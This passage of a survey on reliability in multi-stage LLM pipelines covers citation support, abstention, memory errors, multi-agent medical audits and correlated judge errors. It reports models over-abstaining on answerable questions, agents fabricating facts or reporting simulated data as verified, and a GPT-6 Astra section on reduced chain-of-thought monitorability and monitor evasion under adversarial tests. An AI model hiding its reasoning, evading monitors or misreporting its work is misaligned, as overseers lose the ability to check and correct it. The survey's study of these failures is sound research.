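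Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a wider gap in web research. They tested 14 models and used a language model to compare each cited sentence with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. The support figures may be somewhat low, because the software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and may have included statements that the tested model did not mean to attribute to that source.

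More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. When an evidence stage reports that it consulted more sources, its citations may therefore be worse.

Other measurements gave better or much worse results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search. Hirsch and colleagues used a stricter measure that also counts a missing citation as a failure when a sentence needs one. On that measure AI-Q scored 58.7 per cent, ModelScope's MS-Agent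 28.5 per cent and TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, 7.1 per cent.

| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong | Citations to real papers that lead to the right paper | 84 to 89 per cent, depending on the judge |
| DeepResearch Bench | Cited claims that the page supports | 78 to 94 per cent |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of sentence and citation in which the page supports the facts | 39 to 77 per cent for leading commercial models |
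| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences needing a citation that have one which supports them | 7 to 59 per cent |

Different ways of counting explain part of this range, so a builder who quotes "citation accuracy" without defining it tells the reader very little. But the figures in every row are far below the reliability of the links.

As a simple repair, Hirsch and colleagues also gave the agent that writes AI-Q's report the raw snippets instead of the researcher's notes. On a larger set of questions, the share of sentences with proper support rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent, and the quality of the reports did not change noticeably. The standard errors are about four points, so some of the gain may be due to chance. But passing on the original words has little downside and removes the step in which most of the notes went wrong.

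### Do models stop when the evidence runs out?

In the simplest design, the model that writes the answer also decides whether it has enough evidence. Chen and colleagues tested 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters this way. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, then gave it 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. Each model still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 per cent of the questions with insufficient evidence. Some models also refused questions that they could have answered, up to 29.7 per cent of them.

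One of their examples shows why this is difficult. A system needs two passages to say when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, one that names Bong Joon-ho and another that gives his year of birth. If the second passage instead mentions an award the film won in 2019, the evidence is still on topic and contains a year, but it doesn't include the director's year of birth.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, greatly reduced unsupported claims with a single instruction. He asked two small models three-part questions, on subjects such as studying in Britain, and supplied reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Without guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 per cent of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 per cent. When he told them to answer only from the material and to say so when it didn't cover something, the rates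 fell to 0 and 6 per cent respectively.

The type of gap may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Mohammadi removed everything about one part of a question, so the gap was fairly easy to see, whereas Chen and colleagues often left material that looked like an answer. Mohammadi cites Setiawan's finding that an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but poorly when it was misleading. *CLADE* (2026), which tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, also supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B abstained 83.8 per cent of the time on pages with no information about the answer, but only 55.3 per cent of the time on pages that gave just the answer's general category, and many of the extra answers were wrong.

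Using a bigger model won't necessarily help. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models of its time and found that larger ones were no better at abstaining. Those models are now old, and most of the others mentioned here are small, so the newest systems may do better, but builders can't count on that.

A model that follows instructions can still overstate its source. In Mohammadi's test, "most programmes require 6.5" on an English exam became "the score needed is 6.5". After the instruction, Haiku flagged such additions in 2 and 8 per cent of the covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the same answers, flagged them in 17 and 19 per cent. Mohammadi's own blind labels often differed from both judges' labels on these cases, so the true rate is uncertain.

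A sensible alternative is to check the evidence separately before the model answers. Chen and colleagues' RINSE checks for three faults: parts of the question that no passage covers, passages that are on topic but don't offer an answer, and passages that together don't provide an answer. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of evidence, it scored the sufficient one higher about 84 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for a leading commercial model asked directly. A pipeline would still need a cut-off score below which it stops, and ranking pairs well doesn't show that one cut-off works for every kind of question.

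An agent can also stop when it should answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that many models relied on a single source when the documents contradicted each other. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction in every such task, but it also abstained on 25.9 per cent of the questions for which it had enough information, the highest rate of any model tested.

An abstention also doesn't prove that the evidence stage failed. With the small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer. In 33 of them the packet contained the complete evidence, so better searching would not have helped. The judge abstained in 15 of these 33 cases, and the system's own validation rules overturned a definite verdict in the other 18. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed. The judge correctly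 reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

### What happens when the evidence degrades

Most of these tests look at a single answer. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) examined how a whole pipeline handles damaged evidence. It used 60 cases based on consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each case came in four versions: a clean one, a compressed one that lost detail, one with required items missing, and one with conflicting or distracting material. Every version went through a decision step, an audit step that looked for problems, and an escalation step meant to recover from them. Of the 720 calls, all to the model GLM-5.2, 713 left a usable record.

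Rahman measured whether the stage succeeded and whether each output was well formed, meaning that a program could read it and find the required fields.

| Evidence | Well-formed decisions | Well-formed audits | Well-formed escalations | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 of 59 | 30 of 58 | 25 of 60 | 85, all the well-formed outputs |
| Compressed | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 |
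| Items missing | 35 of 60 | 41 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 0 |
| Conflicting | 46 of 58 | 52 of 59 | 37 of 59 | 0 |

Overall, 48 per cent of outputs were well formed on clean evidence, compared with 72 per cent on degraded evidence. An engineer who monitored only the format checks would have concluded that the pipeline worked better on bad evidence. Typed outputs are one of the main attractions of a staged pipeline, but this result shows that their format is a poor guide to their content.

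The audit step flagged the degradation in all 141 of its readable outputs on degraded evidence, although six of them also carried a marker for false assurance. The escalation step recovered none of its 112 readable cases, so detecting the problem did not lead to repairing it.

However, the zeros for stage success may partly reflect correct behavior by the model. Rahman counted an output as successful only if it was well formed and the model itself had given a positive judgment of validity. If the model correctly stated that a case with missing items had too little evidence to support a valid decision, that output would count as a failure. The all-or-nothing pattern in the table fits this explanation quite well, but no person independently checked whether the model's judgments were right.

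The rise in well-formed output is also weaker than it looks. Only about half of the clean outputs were readable, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the increases for cases with missing items were small enough that they could be due to chance. Only 17 of the 60 clean cases got through all three steps. Rahman used one model and ran the experiment once.

The finding about recovery is less surprising but more useful to a builder. A model can't restore a missing document by reasoning about its absence. Rahman did not test whether another search, a different model or a human reviewer would have recovered the cases. Code could use the audit flag to trigger a new search or a hold.

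### What Pramana adds

Claim-verification protocols try to make each piece of evidence checkable by outsiders. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a common format in which an agent attaches a record to every important claim. The format, usually written Pramana, extends the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents. It takes its name from the term in Indian philosophy for a means of valid knowledge, and it sorts claims into four types:

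- A measurement claim reports a value, and the check compares it with the source record.
- An inference claim draws a conclusion, and the check replays the reasoning from the stated premises.
- An analogy claim compares a case with a known one, and the check recalculates their similarity.
- A citation claim includes a verbatim excerpt, and the check fetches the source and looks for that excerpt.

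Each check returns one of three results: verified, rejected or unverifiable. In Kadaboina's example, an insurance agent offers an applicant "tier 2" pricing. A measurement claim records the applicant's debts, credit score and claims history. An inference claim states the premises (such as a credit score of at least 700) and the rule that leads from them to the price. A citation claim quotes the company's policy. An examiner can later rerun the checks on all three claims. As Kadaboina acknowledges, the checks show whether the agent applied the rule as written, but not whether the rule is fair.

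A program that checks by comparing values or searching for an excerpt will return the same answer each time it gets the same source. When a language model checks by replaying an inference, the answer may differ between runs, and the record contains only what the model received and returned.

The protocol is good at checking that a source exists, but it only partly checks that the source is current. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the source at retrieval, and a citation check must reject the claim if the source has changed since then. But an obsolete guideline that nobody has edited will pass, and a trivial edit to an ordinary web page would be enough to cause a rejection.

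The protocol would catch some unsupported citations but miss others. In the vaccine example, if the agent had to quote a sentence about 91 per cent efficacy from the ophthalmology paper, the check would find no such sentence and reject the citation. That would be an improvement over testing the link. But an agent could also quote a genuine sentence about eye disease and attach it to the vaccine claim. The citation check, as Kadaboina describes it, looks for the excerpt in the source but doesn't test whether the excerpt supports the claim. The overstated exam score would also pass, because "most programmes require 6.5" is in the material.

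Kadaboina tested the protocol's design more thoroughly than its use. A model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, found no violation of the protocol's rules in 38,563 states, but the insurance example used stand-in data and no regulator has tried the records. Pramana also cannot determine whether the evidence is sufficient or whether other evidence conflicts with it. It checks only the claims an agent makes, so an agent can leave out an unfavourable study and still produce a file in which every claim is verified.

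## What is lost or distorted in reasoning, routing and memory?

Even when the evidence stage puts the right documents in the packet, a model still has to draw a conclusion from them, the software has to route the case, and later steps have to rely on what earlier steps wrote. Nearly all of this passes through text that one model call writes and another reads. This text is easy to log, but the log may not show where a decision went wrong.

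### Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. The model generates both the reasoning and the answer one token at a time, and nothing in that process forces the reasoning to describe the computation behind the answer, although reviewers naturally treat it as an explanation.

The model may effectively settle on an answer internally and then write an argument for it. It may also do part of the reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that if developers penalise certain content in a model's reasoning during training, they create pressure for the model to hide its intentions while keeping the behaviour.

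Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the model's actual computation. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test in which the experimenter changes a factor in the prompt that the model cited as decisive, then runs the model again. For example, a model might recommend surgery and cite six weeks of failed physiotherapy as the deciding factor. If the experimenter deletes the physiotherapy from the file and the model still recommends surgery, the explanation was wrong. The operator of a pipeline could run this test on old cases without access to the model's internals. But a pass shows only that the cited factor mattered, and the chain of thought may still have omitted a factor that mattered more.

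Stage boundaries can help a little. If the deliberation step receives only what the investigation step wrote, its conclusion has to come from that text or from the model's weights. If it also receives the whole case file, it can ignore the findings and start again, and the log will still look as if the conclusion came from the findings. However, a step that can't see the file can't notice when the findings misreport it. A builder could have one step draw a conclusion from the findings alone and another check the findings against the file.

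### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

A model is monitorable if a supervisor can see enough of its reasoning to notice when something is wrong, even without a complete account. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. The card describes a fall in how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, where it gave the model an incentive to evade the monitor. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to Davies and Bearman,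 the card also reports that Astra can complete many more tasks with no written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* cautions that the evidence that the model could evade monitoring comes largely from the adversarial tests. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text, so the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The overview also reports that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

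These caveats are fairly reassuring about how Astra behaves now, but they matter less to someone who wants the chain of thought to explain ordinary decisions to a reviewer. Even if a model hides nothing, needing to write less down will probably leave the reviewer less to check.

Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible and informative, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The architecture may be part of the cause. According to press reports, OpenAI's Astra uses a "looped" design that lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies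 extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose five things: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much more the monitor catches by reading the reasoning than by watching the model's actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have together reported on all five, but no single company has covered them all. The last measure is probably the most useful to someone building a pipeline. If reading the reasoning catches little that the tool calls don't already reveal, the builder would do better to work on gates instead.

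### How one label can remove every later check

A router decides how much scrutiny a case will get, often before anyone has looked at it closely. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines six medical systems in which several model calls play the parts of a clinical team. In one of them, MDAgents, a moderator model labels each question basic, intermediate or advanced. A basic question goes to a single agent, an intermediate one goes to several specialists and then a decision-maker, and an advanced one goes through a series of teams. If the moderator labels a dangerous case basic, there is no later stage to correct the mistake.

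For example, suppose a pipeline gets 50 cases wrong, and its router labels 10 of them low-stakes, so they skip the judge. The judge checks the other 40 and catches 32. Tested on its own, the judge would have a false acceptance rate of 20 per cent, but 18 of the 50 errors, or 36 per cent, get through the pipeline. Ten of those 18 would get through even if the judge caught every error it checked.

Routing errors are also easy to leave out of an evaluation. Zhu and colleagues excluded MDAgents' basic questions when they compiled their list of failures, because those questions involve no collaboration, and their later checks covered only the intermediate and advanced routes. This is reasonable in a study of collaboration, but the study can't measure how many hard cases went to a single agent. Similarly, a company that reviews only its escalated cases won't find the ones that should have been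 escalated but weren't. The obvious remedy is to send a random sample of the cases marked low-stakes through the full set of checks. In Cognitive Core, human reviewers sample the SPOT_CHECK queue but not the decisions marked AUTO, which need sampling most.

A router can also send a case to the wrong specialist. In the systems that chose specialists for each case, Zhu and colleagues found that the role did not match the task in 22.71 per cent of the assignments they audited. On a set of pathology images, the rate was 78.69 per cent. Given a slide of cervical tissue, one system recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

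### Should a model or a program choose the route?

A rule that every tissue slide goes to a pathologist would have prevented that mistake. Code applies such a rule every time, but it can use only the fields it receives. A rule based on claim size, for example, will miss a small claim on which someone's health depends.

A model can notice a mention of chest pain in the free text of a "routine" request. It can also misread that text, respond to flattery or pressure in it, or choose different routes for the same case on different days. When the stakes are high, the safest arrangement is for code to set a minimum level of review that the model can raise but not lower, as in Cognitive Core. The model's mistakes can then waste some of people's time on extra review, but they can't reduce review below the minimum.

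Fixed routes can be wasteful when a stage fails. In *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026) compared three ways of diagnosing a software outage: a single prompt, five stages in a fixed order, and five stages that the software could retry individually. In the last design, which they prefer, each stage reads only the earlier results it has declared as inputs, and the software checks the format of each stage's output before storing it. They then removed a required field from the third stage's output and counted the tokens, the fragments of text that models process, used to recover.

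| Design | Tokens for a normal run | Extra tokens after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 904 | 904 |
| Five stages, fixed order | 2,553 | 1,632 |
| Five stages, individual retries | 2,716 | 436 |

A full run plus one recovery uses about 3,150 tokens in Asthana and colleagues' design and about 1,800 with the single prompt, so the single prompt uses fewer tokens even when it fails once. Asthana and colleagues emphasise how few tokens the recovery itself uses. Format failures were also rare without their intervention, at 2 in 100 stage runs. All three designs reached the right answer every time, so the experiment can't show whether any of them is more accurate.

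Retrying a single stage helps only with errors that a format check can catch. If a stage stores a well-formed but wrong label and someone discovers it later, every stage that used the label has to run again. The design does let a person correct the label and resume from that point without repeating the earlier stages.

### How a conclusion comes back as evidence

Code can ensure that a stored entry comes back exactly as it went in. This isn't enough for an agent, because an intact entry can still be wrong (Wang, Wen and colleagues, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

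Suppose that in March a model reads an ambiguous clinical note and concludes that a patient completed six weeks of physiotherapy. The memory stage stores that sentence. In September the patient appeals about a different treatment. The evidence stage searches the stored entries along with the clinical record, finds the sentence and adds it to the packet. The judge receives a claim with a source, and a program can confirm that the quotation matches the source word for word. But the claim still rests on one guess from March. If the pipeline also stores its new decision, the next search will find two entries that agree.

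*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) examines where such errors enter. The software around an agent moves text between four stores: the current prompt, the session history, a persistent memory, and the outside world of files, websites and databases. A transfer can admit unchecked text, lose information when a model rewrites the text, or restore an earlier state only partly.

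Rewriting memory entries causes some of the worst damage. When a system merges old entries, it may keep a claim but drop the conditions on its use. "A supplier's email says that the invoice is approved" might become "the invoice is approved", and the agent might then pay it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which this problem, called authority collapse, appeared in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

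Summaries of long sessions also lose instructions. In another cited test, the summaries kept on average only 17 per cent of the constraints users had set. An agent told at the start not to contact a customer might do so two hours later. Keeping the constraints in a separate list preserved most of them. On coding tasks, replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them and cost less, so the loss probably comes from the rewriting and not from the shorter prompt.

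### What origin labels and expiry dates can do

An origin label records where an entry came from and how far to trust it. In the physiotherapy example, the label would show that a model inferred the sentence from a particular note in March. The evidence stage could then exclude the sentence as a source and fetch the note instead. In the benchmark on authority collapse, storing an authority label with each entry eliminated the unauthorised actions that the collapse had caused.

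Code should attach the label when a tool returns its result, because a web page can contain text falsely labelled as coming from a trusted source. Merged entries are harder to label. A cautious rule gives a summary the lowest trust level of anything in it, so a single web page can make a whole day's notes untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately. They also acknowledge that some labels need a model's judgment, which an attacker could try to influence.

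A label showing where a memory entry came from doesn't show whether the entry is still true. An expiry date partly addresses this and is easy to enforce in code, but someone has to guess how quickly the fact will change. A job title might be out of date next week, whereas a severe drug allergy should not disappear from memory after six months.

The alternative is to revoke an entry when newer evidence contradicts it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of memories that only ever added entries. Once the facts reversed, those memories did worse than no memory, while revoking contradicted entries maintained accuracy. This evidence supports revocation, not expiry dates. But revocation works only if contradicting evidence appears, so an expiry date is still a useful fallback, preferably one that prompts a fresh check instead of a deletion. In either case, the system needs to track which later conclusions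 relied on the entry.

### Ten ways a team of models can fail

These problems occur together in multi-agent medical systems. Several agents reason about a case, software routes it among them, and each agent's remarks become part of what the others read. Zhu and colleagues tested six systems on six sets of medical questions, three of text and three of images, with four models for each type. They used 100 questions for each combination of system, question set and model, for 14,400 cases in total. In each run, every agent used the same model.

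GPT-5.2 described the errors in 720 of the 3,600 logs collected, and two clinical experts condensed these descriptions into ten types of failure. Two experts then independently annotated another 360 logs and found no missing types. An auditor based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked all 14,400 cases at set points in the discussion, without interfering.

| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
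| An agent reports an observation that the case does not support | 16.63% |
| An agent ignores or misuses the image or text it should examine | 4.59% |
| The assigned specialty does not fit the task | 22.71%, only where systems assign roles per case |
| An agent in a specialist role gives only generic comments | 42.73% |
| Agents repeat their initial views without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
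| Conflicting claims remain unresolved in the discussion | 9.33% |
| An incorrect majority suppresses a correct minority view | 5.11% |
| The decision relies on an agent's role or manner instead of the evidence | 28.76% |
| The decision overlooks contradictions in the supporting arguments | 5.48% |
| The system changes its view between rounds without new information | 18.53%, only where rounds can be compared |

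In one pathology case, an agent first chose the right answer but described the label on a specimen as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description without checking it against the image, and all the agents agreed on the wrong answer. Checking only the first answer would have missed the error because that answer was correct.

The figure for repetition is less alarming than it looks, because it includes every case where repetition occurs even once, and repeating a correct view does no harm in itself. It matters because the discussion rarely provided a second opinion. A reader who sees four agents agree may think four parties examined the scan, when three had only restated what was already in the discussion.

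Reliance on an agent's role, which Zhu and colleagues call authority bias, rose from 35.30 per cent at the first synthesis of views to 68.75 per cent at the third. Several systems hold further rounds only while agents disagree, so the later figures come from harder cases, and the extra discussion may not have caused the whole increase. In one brain scan, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, but the synthesis adopted the view of two agents that called them normal. Rechecking the scan is a better rule than deferring to the radiology agent, though deferring would have given the right answer in this case.

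In the current version of the audit, a minority of agents had the right answer but was overruled in 5.11 per cent of all audited cases. Seck's paper on Cognitive Core quotes a range of 24 to 38 per cent, which comes from an earlier version. Because the audited cases include those in which no agent or every agent started with the right answer, the share of correct minorities that are overruled could be much higher than 5.11 per cent.

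To test the auditor, Zhu and colleagues had three clinical experts judge 200 of its positive findings and 200 of its negative ones without seeing its verdicts. A majority of the experts disagreed with 48 of the positive findings and 6 of the negative ones. The auditor's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.845 out of 1. About a quarter of the positive findings were false alarms, so the common failures are probably somewhat less common than the table suggests. The auditor scored lower, at 0.743, on unsupported observations. It also runs on one of the models it was auditing.

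The teams were not reliably more accurate than one model answering alone. The team scored higher in 57 of the 144 comparisons, the same in 17 and lower in 70. All six systems beat the single model with Gemini 3 Flash on a set of difficult exam questions, but all six did worse with GPT-5.2 on questions about research abstracts. The largest gain was 10 points and the largest loss was 14. Each comparison used at most 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

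HealthcareAgent, which has separate reviewers for ethics, emergencies and medical errors, did worse than the single model in 18 of its 24 comparisons. This shows that adding reviewers can reduce accuracy, but it isn't a fair test of whether they make patients safer, because the comparisons used multiple-choice questions, which give no credit for a useful warning.

### Thirteen steps at 97 per cent

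Most of Seck's appeals went through 13 steps. Suppose each step is right 97 per cent of the time. If failures are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance that all 13 succeed is 0.97 multiplied by itself 13 times:

0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

About one case in three contains at least one error, although every step looks good on its own. To get all 13 steps right in 95 per cent of cases, each step would have to be about 99.6 per cent reliable. Without that improvement, the chance of getting every step right falls to 58 per cent at 18 steps, the number in Seck's account of case B001.

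The estimated chance of a clean run depends heavily on the assumption that stages fail independently. If each of the 13 stages failed on 3 per cent of cases and no two failed on the same case, 61 per cent of runs would be clean. If they all failed on the same cases, 97 per cent would be. Correlated errors therefore make a chain look more reliable, but they also weaken its checks.

Correcting errors matters just as much. If the pipeline caught and corrected half the errors at each step, the effective reliability of a step would be 98.5 per cent, and the chance of a run with no uncorrected errors would rise to 82 per cent. Whether such checks are worth adding depends on how often real systems correct their mistakes.

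### Where errors enter, and why they stay

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on multi-step research questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from their main collection, this error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through, long before the failure became visible. Of all the errors, 42 per cent were wrong decisions made despite adequate information, and another 26 per cent were fabricated facts or results.

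Some steps matter more than others, although the simple calculation treats them as equally important. In 10 runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. Every later step could then be correct in itself and still help answer the wrong question.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error.

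In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents sometimes corrected one mistake and then failed because of another. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any run that an agent rescued. A language model did all the annotation, and the study did not check its agreement with human annotators. The origin it chose was within one step of an earlier human label in 59 per cent of the runs that had one, although the two labels were meant to mark slightly different things.

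The annotator judged that restarting from a saved point would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it. A restart can also be incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the server kept intermediate computations from an abandoned attempt. These changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt.

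Some failures happen outside the agents' listed steps, so multiplying the reliabilities of those steps does not account for them. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of one system and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

Better records of transfers could make repair easier. Shah and Kathrotia built software that records what enters and leaves each store, and tested it on 240 controlled runs, half of them with an inserted fault such as a lost source label or a dropped constraint. Using the full record, they detected the fault and identified the exact step responsible in 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7 per cent using only a log of tool calls. When the record omitted which entry came from which, they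 identified the right step in only 48.3 per cent of the faulty runs.

Those results are probably close to the best case, since Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the records designed to reveal them, and they have not yet tested the software on live workloads. But the records take up only about 500 bytes per transfer, and checks in ordinary code caught 91.7 per cent of the faulty runs without calling a model. In the runs those checks missed, a summary had dropped constraints without losing any name or number that a program could search for.

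## When does a separate judging stage catch errors?

Wang and colleagues list several controls that could have addressed most of the failures they studied, including an independent judge that reads the contradicting evidence agents ignored. This is a forecast, because nobody added a judge and reran the tasks. Where researchers have tested judges, the results vary widely with the set-up. In one experiment described below, the same model rejects 3 per cent of correct actions under one arrangement and all of them under another.

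### What a pass is worth

The false acceptance rate measures only how often the judge passes the worker's wrong answers. To know how likely a passed answer is to be right, a builder also needs to know how often the judge passes right answers.

Suppose a worker produces 1,000 answers and gets 80 per cent of them right. The judge passes 95 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. So 760 of the 800 right answers pass, along with 60 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 820 answers that pass, about 93 per cent are right.

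The calculation is easier to extend if it uses odds. Before the check there are four right answers for every wrong one, which makes the odds 4 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by the ratio of the judge's two pass rates:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate for right answers ÷ pass rate for wrong answers)

4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of about 93 per cent. By Bayes' rule, how much a pass raises the odds depends only on the ratio of the judge's pass rate for correct answers to its pass rate for wrong ones. A judge that passes 95 per cent of both leaves the odds at 4 to 1, however thorough its written comments look.

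Rejections, by contrast, become less reliable as the worker improves. Of the 180 answers that this judge rejects, 140 are wrong, so a rejection is well worth investigating. But if 99 per cent of the worker's answers were right, the same judge would reject about 57 in every 1,000, and only 7 of those would be wrong.

### Why extra checks stop helping

Now suppose the pipeline runs the judge three times and accepts an answer only if it passes every time. If the verdicts are independent, passing one check doesn't make a wrong answer more likely to pass the next. The odds that an accepted answer is correct then rise to 4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.30)³, or about 127 to 1, which is 99 per cent confidence.

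But the judge may consistently miss certain errors. Suppose 50 of the worker's 200 errors always pass, perhaps because both models misread the same rule. If the judge also passes 10 of the other 150, its false acceptance rate is still 30 per cent. After three checks, all 50 of those errors remain, and almost all the others have been caught. About 686 right answers also remain, so the chance that a remaining answer is right is still only about 93 per cent.

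| Checks passed | Confidence if errors pass independently | Confidence if a quarter of errors always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90.5% |

The two judges look identical in a test that runs each judge once per answer. With the judge that has the blind spot, confidence peaks after two checks and then falls, because every further check discards 5 per cent of the remaining right answers and none of the blind-spot errors.

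Jiangang Han, an independent researcher, generalises this example. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each error its own probability of passing a check, written α. If the judge always passes right answers, then:

odds after k passes = odds before ÷ (average of αᵏ over the worker's errors)

When every error has the same α, this reduces to the multiplication rule for independent checks. When α varies, the average of αᵏ shrinks more slowly as k grows. In the blind-spot example, the average α is 0.30. If the checks were independent, 9 errors in every 100 would pass twice (0.30² = 0.09), but the average of α² is about 0.25, so about 25 do.

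Han summarises the variation in one correlation parameter:

ρ = variance of α ÷ (average α × (1 − average α))

ρ equals the correlation between two verdicts on the same error. When ρ is 0, all errors are equally likely to pass, and when it is 1, each error either always passes or never does. In the blind-spot example, ρ is about 0.78.

Even a much milder correlation makes repeated checks less reliable. In Han's main example, the worker is right half the time, the judge passes 30 per cent of errors and the correlation ρ is 0.3. After five passes, confidence is 95.3 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent if the checks were independent. After ten passes it is 98.2 per cent, and the independence formula understates the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000.

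Each repeated check by the same judge catches a smaller share of the remaining errors, because the errors that survive the first check are mostly those that are hard for the judge to detect. By Han's formulas, this judge passes 30 per cent of errors at the first check, 51 per cent of the survivors at the second and 62 per cent of what remains at the third.

If some errors always pass, more checks by the same kind of judge can raise the odds that an accepted answer is right only up to a limit. That limit is the prior odds divided by the share of errors that always pass. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 and a quarter of errors always pass, the limit is 16 to 1, or a 94 per cent chance of being right. The pipeline approaches this limit only if the judge never rejects a right answer.

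Real judges sometimes reject right answers, and they are much more likely to reject some right answers than others. In one of Han's simulations, the judge passes 67 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones on average. Confidence rises to 78.7 per cent after five checks, then falls to 62.3 per cent after twenty, whereas the independence formula gives almost 100 per cent.

Han proposes estimating ρ by collecting the worker's own errors, running the judge on each one twice and counting how often it passes the error both times. In simulation, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274 when the true value was 0.30. The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one judge that always passed a tenth of the errors and another that passed the same tenth 97 per cent of the time. Their ceilings were 91 and 100 per cent, but the two judges were barely distinguishable with five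 verdicts per error and clearly different only with fifty.

All of Han's tests use synthetic data, and he knows of no one who has measured this correlation for a real worker and judge. The model also treats the checks as interchangeable, so it can't predict how much a different kind of judge would help, and measuring that requires experiments.

### Do judges and workers make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

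Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A judge from another company may therefore still make the same errors as the model it checks.

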